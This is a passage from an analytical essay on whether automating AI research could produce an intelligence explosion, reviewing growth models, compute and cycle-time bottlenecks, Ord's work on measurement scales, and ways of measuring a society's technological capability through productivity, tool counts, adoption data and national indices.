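Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the automated share indirectly from METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. He uses 96 tasks with known human completion times to estimate how much work is in tasks of each length. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This gives task-share returns of 3.45.

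Because every input is uncertain, he also runs 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges:

| | Baseline | 95 percent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 percent |
| Task-share returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 percent |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49 percent |

An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. In another 37 percent, the automated share grows fast enough but efficiency does not. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because its returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more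 than knowing all the other inputs together.

The efficiency result is fragile even by these standards. The baseline counts only staff as research input. Tadepalli's high estimate of input growth also counts computing power for experiments, which lowers the efficiency returns to 0.8. One of his four efficiency studies found that most of the efficiency gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that work better at larger scales. The gain that did not depend on scale was only 2.6-fold. Efficiency might therefore grow much more slowly in an explosion with fixed hardware than it has on average historically.

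The task-share estimate also has weak points. Tadepalli fits the distribution of task lengths to only 15 of the 96 tasks, those that take people more than four hours. If he used a one-hour cutoff instead, a doubling of the time horizon would automate about 30 percent of the remaining work. That change alone would reduce the returns to about 1.4, still above the threshold. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so he takes the value 0.61 from a model of the whole economy.

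He acknowledges that the model leaves out the computing power for experiments and cannot describe what would happen after full automation. He also acknowledges that the growth rates in his ratios come from different years, and that if AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as higher efficiency on that task.

This last limit means the problem with Radford and the students partly remains. Within a single task, the model still treats a brilliant result as equivalent to many adequate ones. Tadepalli considers this more acceptable for one task than for research as a whole. That seems right for writing code, but less so for choosing research directions, which is also one of the tasks. The model separates general ability into two useful parts but does not include general intelligence.

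### AI capabilities as a separate variable

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the capabilities of AI models, a variable closer to general intelligence, from the efficiency of the algorithms used to train them. Better algorithms and more computing power for training both raise capabilities, and more capable models then help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of these two effects of efficiency on capabilities and of capabilities on new algorithms. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 2 percent, and each 1 percent gain in capabilities raises the flow of improvements by 0.3 percent, the loop raises that flow by 0.6 percent. For progress to accelerate by itself, the direct effect of existing algorithms on new ones would have to add more than 0.4 percent.

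To quantify the loop, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9 percent.

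Reaching the threshold would have required a ninefold gain over the same 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they expect each point's value to be rising as AI takes over more research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak on average over that period, but not that it is still too weak.

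A single index also hides differences between abilities. Cunningham and colleagues therefore describe a version with "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so AI could get better at optimising code at an accelerating rate without improving nearly as fast at running a hospital. Skill at AI research drives progress in this version, and general intelligence is at most a by-product.

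Even within AI research, progress may come in spurts. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced that process's computing needs to almost nothing, training would need about half as much computing power in total. The other process would then use nearly all of it, so further gains would depend on improving that process too.

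### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. If hardware stays fixed, a growing AI workforce has to share the same number of chips for experiments.

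How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily a laboratory can use more of one when it has less of the other. When they count all research computing power as one input, the elasticity is about 2.6, so extra researchers can replace much of the missing computing power. When they account for experiments on the largest AI models needing more computing power every year, the elasticity is close to zero. Each researcher then needs a fixed amount of computing power, so a laboratory that adds a million AI researchers without adding chips gains almost nothing.

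The choice between the two depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Researchers could plausibly also do more with the same chips by using more efficient algorithms, which reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and abundant AI labour, which could find bugs in advance and stop unpromising runs early. But small experiments could miss methods that work only at large scale. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and computing power, and they plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity better.

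The evidence that gains depend on scale is similarly ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms have no effect until developers have enough computing power to use them. In that case, an AI workforce with fixed hardware could keep inventing algorithms without producing better models. But developers may have found mostly methods that work best at large scale because they expected more chips each year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit the chips they have.

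### Chips, factories and the wider economy

An AI workforce could also work on the hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves software. In the second, it designs better chips, and in the third, AI and robots build more chips, including the factories and the supply of raw materials. If the loops start in that order, they could lead to three kinds of explosion:

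| Explosion | What AI improves | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and other software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50 percent |
| AI-technology | Software and chip design | Many months to produce the new chips | About 75 percent |
| Full-stack | Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build new factories | About 90 percent |

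The percentages are the three authors' judgments and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The chances rise down the table because each explosion includes the loops of the ones above it. Chip research has also had better returns than software research. Historically, each doubling of hardware research has produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. For chip production, the authors argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots. Any improvement in the robots would then accelerate growth, unless raw materials became harder to obtain.

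These three explosions involve different parts of technological capability. A software explosion improves what AI systems can do with existing chips, while a full-stack explosion also involves mines, machine tools and power stations. Techne would grow in all three, because programs are artifacts too, but only the full-stack explosion renews the physical tools that the other two depend on.

Several loops can also explode together when none of them would alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Suppose there are two sectors, software and chips. In each, the rate of progress is proportional to the sector's own technology level to the power 0.7, multiplied by the other sector's level to the power 0.4. If one sector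 stood still, growth in the other would slow down, since 0.7 is less than 1. But if both have the same level X and grow together, then

dX/dt = kX^1.1

which is explosive. The model has an economic loop as well, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to infinite output within six years. This date depends on spillovers between sectors continuing at the assumed strength. Still, the simulation shows why a software loop that is too weak by itself does not rule out an explosion.

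The wider economy also contains more tasks that could hold up progress. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply a task model similar to Tadepalli's to economic growth. A weak link is a task that limits output because other tasks cannot replace it. For example, if a factory takes ten months to build and machines eliminate nine of those months, construction becomes ten times as fast. Making the machines a thousand times better would not shorten the last month if it were spent waiting for concrete to harden or an inspector to visit.

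Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's second condition, but his estimate that automation is fast enough comes from tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It is weak evidence of how quickly AI will learn to run a mine or build a chip factory, the tasks that matter most for a full-stack explosion.

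## Does the choice of quantity change whether growth explodes?

Thorstad defines a singularity hypothesis as having three parts: a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will cause a break in human history. Thorstad chooses general intelligence as the quantity, while most models of AI research use labour or efficiency. The choice could affect the claim about acceleration, because one quantity may accelerate while another does not. Even two people who both study intelligence may disagree about whether it accelerates if they measure it differently. Toby Ord works through these problems in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026).

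### Rescaling the same progress

Ord's main example is chess, where the usual Elo rating is logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) had already made this point about measures of intelligence, and it applies to efficiency too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If the pace was steady, efficiency grew exponentially, by about 2.5-fold a year, but the number of doublings grew linearly, by about 1.35 a year.

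Whether a quantity becomes infinite in finite time depends much less on the scale. If it does, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. The table shows this for the hyperbolic path with r = 2, a starting value of 1 and k = 0.1 per year.

| Years | 0 | 9 | 9.9 | 9.99 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Infinite |
| Logarithm of A (base 10) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Infinite |

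Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. Switching between similar measures can't turn an explosive model into a non-explosive one, provided the modeller converts the equation along with the variable. For example, if A follows dA/dt = kA², its natural logarithm B follows dB/dt = ke^B, not dB/dt = kB².

The choice of quantity can, however, change whether growth accelerates. Suppose dA/dt = A ln A. Ord thinks this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the total, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Starting from 2.7, A reaches about 15, then 1,540, then 460 million after one, two and three units of time. Its growth rate keeps rising, but A never becomes infinite. The logarithm of A grows at a constant percentage rate. Forecasters who predict that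 AI progress will accelerate therefore need to specify the scale they are using.

Similar measures can still differ greatly at the finite levels that matter in practice. Measured by the logarithm in the table, progress is one unit in the first nine years, another in the next 11 months and a third in the next 33 days. Since nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, such differences may matter more than the shared date of the explosion.

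### Measures with a ceiling

Some changes of measure remove the infinity. Ord compares mean time between failures, the average time a system works before making a mistake, with reliability, the percentage of tasks it gets right. In the invented numbers below, reliability rises by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Reliability | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
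| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column follows a hyperbolic curve, but reliability has improved at a steady pace, and in month 10 the system simply stops making mistakes. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from his choice of coordinates, whereas the one at the centre remains in any coordinates.

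METR's time horizon resembles a mean time between failures, so even an infinite one would only mean perfect reliability on the kind of task METR uses. It is also a poor candidate for the driver of progress because it doesn't measure speed. An AI system that never makes a mistake may still need a month for each piece of research.

Efficiency may also be too narrow a measure. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but Ord doubts that current methods would succeed in fields without a clear way to score results. Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency could accelerate while the capabilities of AI models stop at a ceiling. General intelligence would then stay finite even if efficiency exploded.

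It is an open question whether general intelligence and techne are similar in Ord's sense. Cognitive ability might keep rising while the machines it is used to design run into limits on energy and materials. A model of cognitive ability alone would then show an explosion that a model of techne would not.

### Improvement in discrete cycles

The equations so far assume that every improvement takes effect at once. Real AI systems improve in steps, because a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart.

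Suppose an AI system starts at level 2 and improves at a rate of A² per year. If the improvement were continuous, the level would become infinite after six months. If the system instead improves once a year, each time by the square of its current level, the results are very different:

| Year | Level | Average doubling time over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – |
| 1 | 6 | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 42 | 4.3 months |
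| 3 | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 4 | 3,263,442 | 1.1 months |

This growth is extremely fast, but the level never becomes infinite, because only finitely many cycles fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, while the generation time, which is how long one cycle takes, stays at a year. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time itself shrinks towards zero, fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. The level must also grow without limit over those cycles, but the gain per cycle doesn't have to increase.

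His simplified version of Solomonoff's model meets both conditions. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Growth can fail to explode even if each cycle is shorter than the last. If cycles take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, the first thousand take 7.5 years and the first million take 14.4, and the total grows without limit. But if the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years instead of 1/n, infinitely many cycles fit into about 101 years. Nobody could detect such a small difference in data from real laboratories.

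### Factories and experiments in the loop

The minimum generation time depends on what the loop includes. Ord's examples range from seconds for an AI system that redesigns the software around itself, to months for a better training method, to decades for a new chipmaking technology. He expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

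A modeller who treats intelligence as the driver of progress may assume that each cycle is mostly thinking, which faster computers can shorten. Improving techne also requires experiments and factories. In the following invented example, thinking takes six months in the first cycle and that time halves with each later cycle, while the tracked quantity doubles every cycle.

| What a cycle includes | First cycle | Lower limit | Growth after five years |
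|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | 6 months | Zero | Infinite after one year |
| Thinking and 3 months of experiments | 9 months | 3 months | 65,536-fold |
| Thinking, 3 months of experiments and 15 months of construction | 24 months | 18 months | 4-fold |

The example assumes that experiments and construction never get faster. If they also halved in length with every cycle, the loop in the last row would reach infinity after four years. So growth can reach infinity in finite time even if the first cycle is long, unless later cycles have a minimum length.

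There are good reasons to expect such a limit. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity no number of today's engineers could double within ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI experiments also contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one.

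Trammell doesn't think this limit is permanent, because an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once. But other parts of the cycle could get longer. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that the cost of validating new systems may rise, and that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next.

### Fast growth with a minimum cycle time

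A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in finite time but still allows very fast growth. If every cycle in Ord's version of Solomonoff's model takes at least three months, computers double in speed after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, and every three months from then on. By year ten they are about 540 million times as fast as they were at the start.

Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion could plausibly go through phases like these. Progress would be exponential at first, at the pace of human research, and then faster than exponential while AI shortens the research cycles. It would become exponential again at machine speed and finally level off near a ceiling, such as the best possible software for a given type of chip. He adds that growth could be dangerous even if it stayed exponential, because AI that made research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress each year.

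A loop with long cycles can also grow quickly if each cycle produces a large enough gain. With 18-month cycles, a 64-fold gain per cycle gives the same average growth as doubling every three months. That would be a very large gain for one new generation of factories, but the factories would add chips and power as well as ideas.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a related speed limit from a continuous model with a delay. He defines a reproduction number, which compares how strongly an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly research gets harder. When this number is above 1, small improvements amplify themselves. More chips or researchers speed up the amplification, but the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number each cycle. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect takes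 at least six months to double.

In Trammell's model, whether and how fast progress explodes depends on how quickly people and AI systems get better at dividing research among many workers. If this ability keeps pace with the growing number of AI researchers, progress explodes as in the standard models. If it lags behind that number but still improves faster than technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

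Feedback loops that involve the physical economy would probably be slower than those in software. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that loops outside algorithmic research may take five to 20 years instead of a few months. It says feedback loops could still make society change 10 or even 100 times as fast.

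### A model with two variables

Intelligence and technology can also appear in one model as separate variables. The following equations are an invented illustration, not a published model:

dI/dt = I^a T^b

dT/dt = I^c T^d

- I is cognitive ability and T is technology.
- a and d measure how strongly each variable feeds its own growth.
- b measures how much better technology, such as faster chips, speeds up the growth of cognitive ability.
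- c measures how much greater cognitive ability speeds up the growth of technology.

All four exponents are positive, and a and d are below 1, so neither variable would explode if the other stood still. Whether they explode together follows from their percentage growth rates:

1. The growth rate of I is T^b / I^(1−a). It rises only if T grows more than (1−a)/b times as fast as I.
2. The growth rate of T is I^c / T^(1−d). It rises only if T grows less than c/(1−d) times as fast as I.
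3. Both can happen at once only if (1−a)/b is less than c/(1−d), which is the same as b·c > (1−a)(1−d).
4. If this condition holds, the two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio between those limits. Both then keep rising, and I and T grow hyperbolically towards infinity on the same date.

With a = d = 0.5, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.25. Growth does not explode if b = c = 0.4, since their product is 0.16, but it does if b = c = 0.6, since their product is 0.36. When both variables start at 1, they stay equal, so each follows dX/dt = X^0.9 when b = c = 0.4 and dX/dt = X^1.1 when b = c = 0.6. The table gives the value of I.

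| Time | T stays at 1 | b = c = 0.4 | b = c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 30.25 | 613 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 36 | 1,024 | Infinite |

Accepting Jebari and Lundborg's distinction between intelligence and technology therefore does not settle whether growth explodes, because that depends on the cross effects b and c. These effects multiply, so a strong one can't make up for the absence of the other. The effect c is small if intelligent machines spend most of their time waiting for factories, and b is small if better factories do little for the machines' cognitive ability. Good's original argument does not depend on either effect if a is above 1, because cognitive ability then explodes even when technology stays constant.

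The exponents are meaningful only once the modeller has fixed a scale. In the explosive case, measuring cognitive ability by the square of I raises a from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers c from 0.6 to 0.3. The condition becomes 0.18 > 0.125, which still holds. This agrees with Ord's result, since I and its square are similar measures.

Some published models have the same structure, including the example with two research sectors from Davidson and colleagues. If I stands for knowledge and T for capital, the condition also becomes the one in Sandberg's survey, which requires the exponents on capital and existing technology to add up to more than 1. Burtsev finds a similar effect between laboratories. Suppose that each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to half as much further improvement there and 0.6 times as much at the other. Neither laboratory would sustain the process alone, but together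 they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

Including factories lengthens the generation time, but it may also make an explosion easier by strengthening the feedback. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to produce more machines would greatly raise economic growth, while automating research alone might not. Such machines would bring d close to 1. If d is 0.95 and a is still 0.5, b and c need to be only about 0.16 each.

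### What the power laws leave out

The two-variable model leaves out the time each cycle takes. If both variables change only once per unit of time, the explosive case reaches about 7,900 rather than infinity after ten units. The model also has no ceiling. Ord attributes this to the power-law form, in which diminishing returns can slow growth but never stop it.

Multiplying powers of I and T also implies that enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. In the explosive case, if technology fell to a hundredth of its level, 250 times as much cognitive ability would keep I growing by the same amount per unit of time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* treats this form as intermediate between inputs that readily replace each other and complements. With strong complements, the scarcer input determines the pace of progress, much as the lower of the two returns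 does in Tadepalli's conditions for complementary tasks.

The model holds its four exponents constant, but their real values probably change as AI takes over new work or runs into new bottlenecks. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. For example, growth in some measure of AI may look hyperbolic if it is 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure grows about 310-fold in the first year and never becomes infinite. Ord regards measured returns as limited evidence, and would also look at how they are changing and how far the generation time can still fall. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

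## How can the technological capability of a society be measured?

Nobody needs a precise measure to agree with Jebari and Lundborg that techne has grown since the Stone Age. A growth model needs one, because its exponents describe how much faster technology improves when its level rises by a given proportion. A measure has to meet three conditions before it can serve as the driver in such a model:

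1. Researchers can determine it without using the progress it is supposed to explain.
2. Its scale means something, so that a score of 20 represents twice as much capability as a score of 10. A ranking is not enough, since growth results can depend on the scale.
3. It belongs to a definite agent or society, such as an engineer, a firm, a country or the whole world.

### Output and the productivity residual

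Economic output is the most obvious measure, since better technology lets a society produce more, but inferring techne from output makes the claim that techne drives growth circular. Suppose output per person rises by 3 percent, and an economist concludes that techne rose by 3 percent and caused the growth. No figures could contradict this explanation. The economist could just as easily say that general intelligence had risen by 3 percent, so this method can't show which of the two drives growth.

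Archaeologists run a similar risk when they compare stone tools by eye. *Measuring the complexity of lithic technology* warns that intuitive definitions of complexity "can easily lead to circular arguments". For example, an archaeologist who rates a tool as advanced because its makers had large brains can't then use that rating as evidence that large brains produced advanced tools.

Total factor productivity is a more careful way of using output. Economists subtract the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output and attribute the rest to productivity:

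productivity growth = output growth − s × capital growth − (1 − s) × labour growth

Here s is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) gives figures for American private businesses outside farming. In 2025 their output grew by 2.6 percent, their capital input by 2.7 percent and their labour input by 1.1 percent. A capital share of about 0.37 fits the Bureau's total for the two inputs, and the calculation is then as follows:

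1. Capital contributes 0.37 × 2.7, or 1.0 percentage points.
2. Labour contributes 0.63 × 1.1, or 0.7 points.
3. The two inputs together account for 1.7 points of growth.
4. The residual is 2.6 − 1.7, or 0.9 points.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own figure is 0.8 percent, and rounding accounts for the difference. New data can change the residual by more than rounding does. In the Bureau's *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025), updated figures for output and hours raised estimated growth in private business productivity by 0.2 percentage points, to 1.5 percent.

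Comin and Hobijn (2009) point out in *The CHAT Dataset* that total factor productivity is "essentially a residual", so it includes influences on output other than technology. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, total factor productivity grew 3.9 percent in 2021 and fell 1.1 percent in 2022. American businesses did not lose about 1 percent of their technology in 2022, so the residual must measure more than technology. It also reflects efficiency, economies of scale and the movement of resources between businesses.

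Labour productivity, another common measure, is output per hour of work, and it ranks the same years differently. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series on labour productivity shows slightly faster growth in 2025 (2.2 percent) than in 2021 (2.0 percent). Total factor productivity grew much faster in 2021 (3.9 percent) than in 2025 (0.8 percent). Hours worked rose by 5.5 percent in 2021 as the economy reopened after the pandemic, and the stock of equipment did not keep up. Having less equipment per hour lowered labour productivity growth that year, but total factor productivity adjusts for this effect.

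Total factor productivity is a poor measure of techne because it removes the effect of equipment. If an engineer buys a lathe, her capital rises, and her total factor productivity rises only if her output grows by more than the lathe's expected contribution. The Bureau also counts software and research as capital. In 2024 these and other kinds of intellectual property accounted for 1.6 of the 2.7 percentage points of growth in capital input. Total factor productivity may suit a growth model that treats capital separately, but techne includes the use of tools. Labour productivity does reflect people's tools, but it is output divided by hours, so the measure is again fully circular.

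An economist can avoid the circularity by using productivity in one period to predict growth in the next, because that prediction can fail. But even a successful prediction would not show whether the residual came from better methods or more able workers.

### Counting tools and their parts

Anthropologists can avoid output altogether by counting tools, as in the studies of Pacific island toolkits. Oswalt (1976), in *An Anthropological Analysis of Food-Getting Technology*, worked out rules for doing this:

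- A part counts if it is physically distinct and makes its own contribution to the tool's structure. A spear with a point, a shaft and a binding has three parts.
- Similar parts that do the same job count once. The poles of a fish weir, a fence across a stream, count as one part whether there are nine of them or 986.
- The material, the maker's skill and the time spent on the work do not affect the count.

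Oswalt applied these rules to the tools that various peoples used to get food. The Tiwi of northern Australia had 11 such tools with a total of 14 parts, or 1.3 parts per tool. The Deg Hit'an of Alaska, whom he calls the Ingalik, had 55 tools with an average of 5.4 parts. That is five times as many tools, about 21 times as many parts, and about four times as many parts per tool. Oswalt preferred parts per tool as a measure of complexity, but the counts don't show which of these ratios, if any, is the ratio of the two peoples' techne.

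A toolkit with more parts is not necessarily more capable. The Santa Fe Institute's *In search of the optimal toolkit* notes that a sharp stick has more uses than a harpoon, and that tools are more specialised in more diverse toolkits. The Gwembe Tonga of southern Africa had 12 kinds of fishing equipment with 55 parts, but this equipment supplied only about 0.5% of their food. They fished partly for recreation and partly because they craved fish with their starchy diet.

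The rules also miss many improvements. A knife with a handle has two parts whether its blade is flint or steel. A flaked stone counts as one part no matter how much work went into it, which is why *Measuring the complexity of lithic technology* proposes counting the steps taken to make it instead. Modern electronics would be even harder to score because similar parts count only once. A chip with 114 billion transistors might score little higher than one with 3,500.

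Oswalt's counts are independent of output and clearly belong to a particular society, so they suit comparisons between small societies with similar needs. They are hard to extend to industrial societies. Oswalt limited his survey to food because counting everything was impractical even for the peoples he studied, such as the Deg Hit'an, who made about 410 kinds of object in all.

### Technologies in use

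For industrial countries, economists can count how widely people use particular technologies. Comin and Hobijn's dataset covers 104 technologies in 161 countries, with some series beginning in the early nineteenth century and the last figures dating from 2003. It contains three kinds of count:

- equipment, such as the tonnage of sailing ships
- work done with a technology, such as tons of steel from a certain type of furnace
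- users, such as households with cable television

Technology use is measured in different units, such as tons or households, so researchers can convert each measure into a usage lag, the number of years since the United States last used the technology as intensively as another country does now. If a country had as many telephones per person in 2000 as the United States had in 1950, its lag would be 50 years. Lags in years are easy to interpret, and researchers can average them across technologies.

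However, usage lags measure how far other countries are behind the United States, whose own lag is always zero, so they can't measure how fast the United States is advancing. This is a serious limitation for models of an intelligence explosion, which describe acceleration in the most advanced technology.

Obsolete technologies can also distort the measure. The number of sailing ships fell as steamships replaced them, so a simple count would show a loss of capability during a period of rapid progress. Comin and Hobijn suggest ending each series when a technology becomes obsolete, for example in the year its use peaks in a given country. The result also depends on which technologies are included. Their dataset has 44 from health care but only two from tourism, so an unweighted average would mostly reflect medicine.

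Two measures of adoption can give opposite results even for the same technologies. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) studied 25 major technologies in 139 countries and separated how long a technology takes to arrive from how intensively people use it afterwards. If two countries' curves for telephone lines have the same shape but one is further to the right, telephones arrived later in that country. If one is lower, people in that country use telephones less.

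On average, a technology took 42 years to reach a country. Over two centuries this delay shrank more in poor countries than in rich ones, so poor countries were catching up by date of arrival. But they were falling behind in intensity of use, where the gap is wider for recent technologies than for old ones. On average, non-Western countries used technologies 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. Intensity of use is probably closer to techne, because a telephone exchange that serves only a few ministries does not help most people solve problems.

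Comin and Mestieri also used their estimates to test whether technology explains income. In 1820 average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. In their model, the changes in adoption alone would have widened the gap by a factor of 2.9, compared with an actual factor of 3.9. This is better evidence than a productivity residual because it starts from counts of telephones and tractors. Adoption still depends partly on income, since richer people buy more telephones. They adjust for this effect, so their result depends partly on how well the adjustment works.

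### National indices

Some researchers combine several kinds of data in one score for each country. UNDP (2001), the United Nations Development Programme, published a Technology Achievement Index, and Archibugi and Coco (2004), in *A New Indicator of Technological Capabilities for Developed and Developing Countries (ArCo)*, revised its method. Both put each component on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

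They then average the components within each category, and average the categories.

| | Technology Achievement Index | ArCo |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 72 | 162 |
| New technology | Domestic patents, royalties from abroad | US patents, scientific articles |
| Technology in use | Internet hosts, telephones, electricity, high- and medium-technology exports | Internet users, telephones, electricity |
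| Skills | Years of schooling, enrolment in science and engineering | The same, plus literacy |
| Highest score | Finland, 0.744 | Sweden, 0.867 |
| Israel's rank | 18th | 4th |
| South Korea's rank | 5th | Below 16th |

Israel ranks higher in ArCo than in UNDP's index largely because the two count different patents. UNDP counted patents that countries granted to their own residents, of which Israel had 74 per million people, Japan 994 and South Korea 779. Archibugi and Coco argue that Japanese and Korean practice inflates these totals, because inventors there have to file a separate application for each claim. They instead counted patents granted in the United States, where Israeli inventors do well. Differences in which countries the indices cover can't explain Israel's higher rank, since ArCo includes more competitors.

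Disagreements this large are not typical. *The technological capabilities of nations* (Archibugi and Filippetti, 2009) reviewed several such indices and found that most of the rankings were fairly consistent, though they differed significantly for some countries. But the indices share many components, so their agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems.

The scores are also hard to interpret as quantities. Finland's score on the UN index is about 11 times that of Mozambique, but Finland used about 260 times as much electricity per person. Both indices use logarithms for telephones and electricity, on the reasoning that the first few telephones matter most. In ArCo, a country with 96 telephones per 1,000 people scores 0.66 for telephones, although it has only a tenth as many as the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The score stops rising once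 a country reaches that average. These components therefore can't measure further progress in the richest countries, where an intelligence explosion would presumably start.

Averaging also fits poorly with Archibugi and Coco's view that the sources of capability are mostly complements, and that excellent infrastructure is useless without skilled people. A country scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0 in the three categories would have the same average as one scoring 0.6 in each. They acknowledge this problem and mention the geometric mean as an alternative, which would give the first country 0 and the second 0.6. But they reject it because it is too sensitive to very low values, which often come from missing data in the poorest countries.

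None of ArCo's components is measured in money, so researchers can compare the index with economic output without counting the same thing twice. But the comparison does not establish whether capability causes growth, because rich countries can also afford more telephones and schools. Archibugi and Coco liken this problem to the question of the chicken and the egg. Schooling also contributes to trained cognitive ability, so researchers could not tell from a rise in the index alone whether techne or intelligence had increased.

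Whether an index describes the average person or the whole country also matters. China ranked only 45th on the UN index, which UNDP says is not a ranking of "technological might". Jones's growth model depends on the total stock of ideas, not the stock per person, so a per-person index is a poor substitute for his technology level.

Techne also includes the use of tools that others invented. When Archibugi and Coco added a category for imported technology, Singapore rose 16 places to fourth. The change is reasonable for a measure of what a country can do, but not for a measure of its ability to invent.

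### Economic complexity

César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann proposed in 2009 that a country's exports could reveal capabilities that nobody has listed. A country can export aircraft engines only if it has all the skills, suppliers and institutions they require, and few countries do. The method has three steps:

1. List the products that make up a larger share of the country's exports than of world trade.
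2. Count these products, and count how many countries export each of them.
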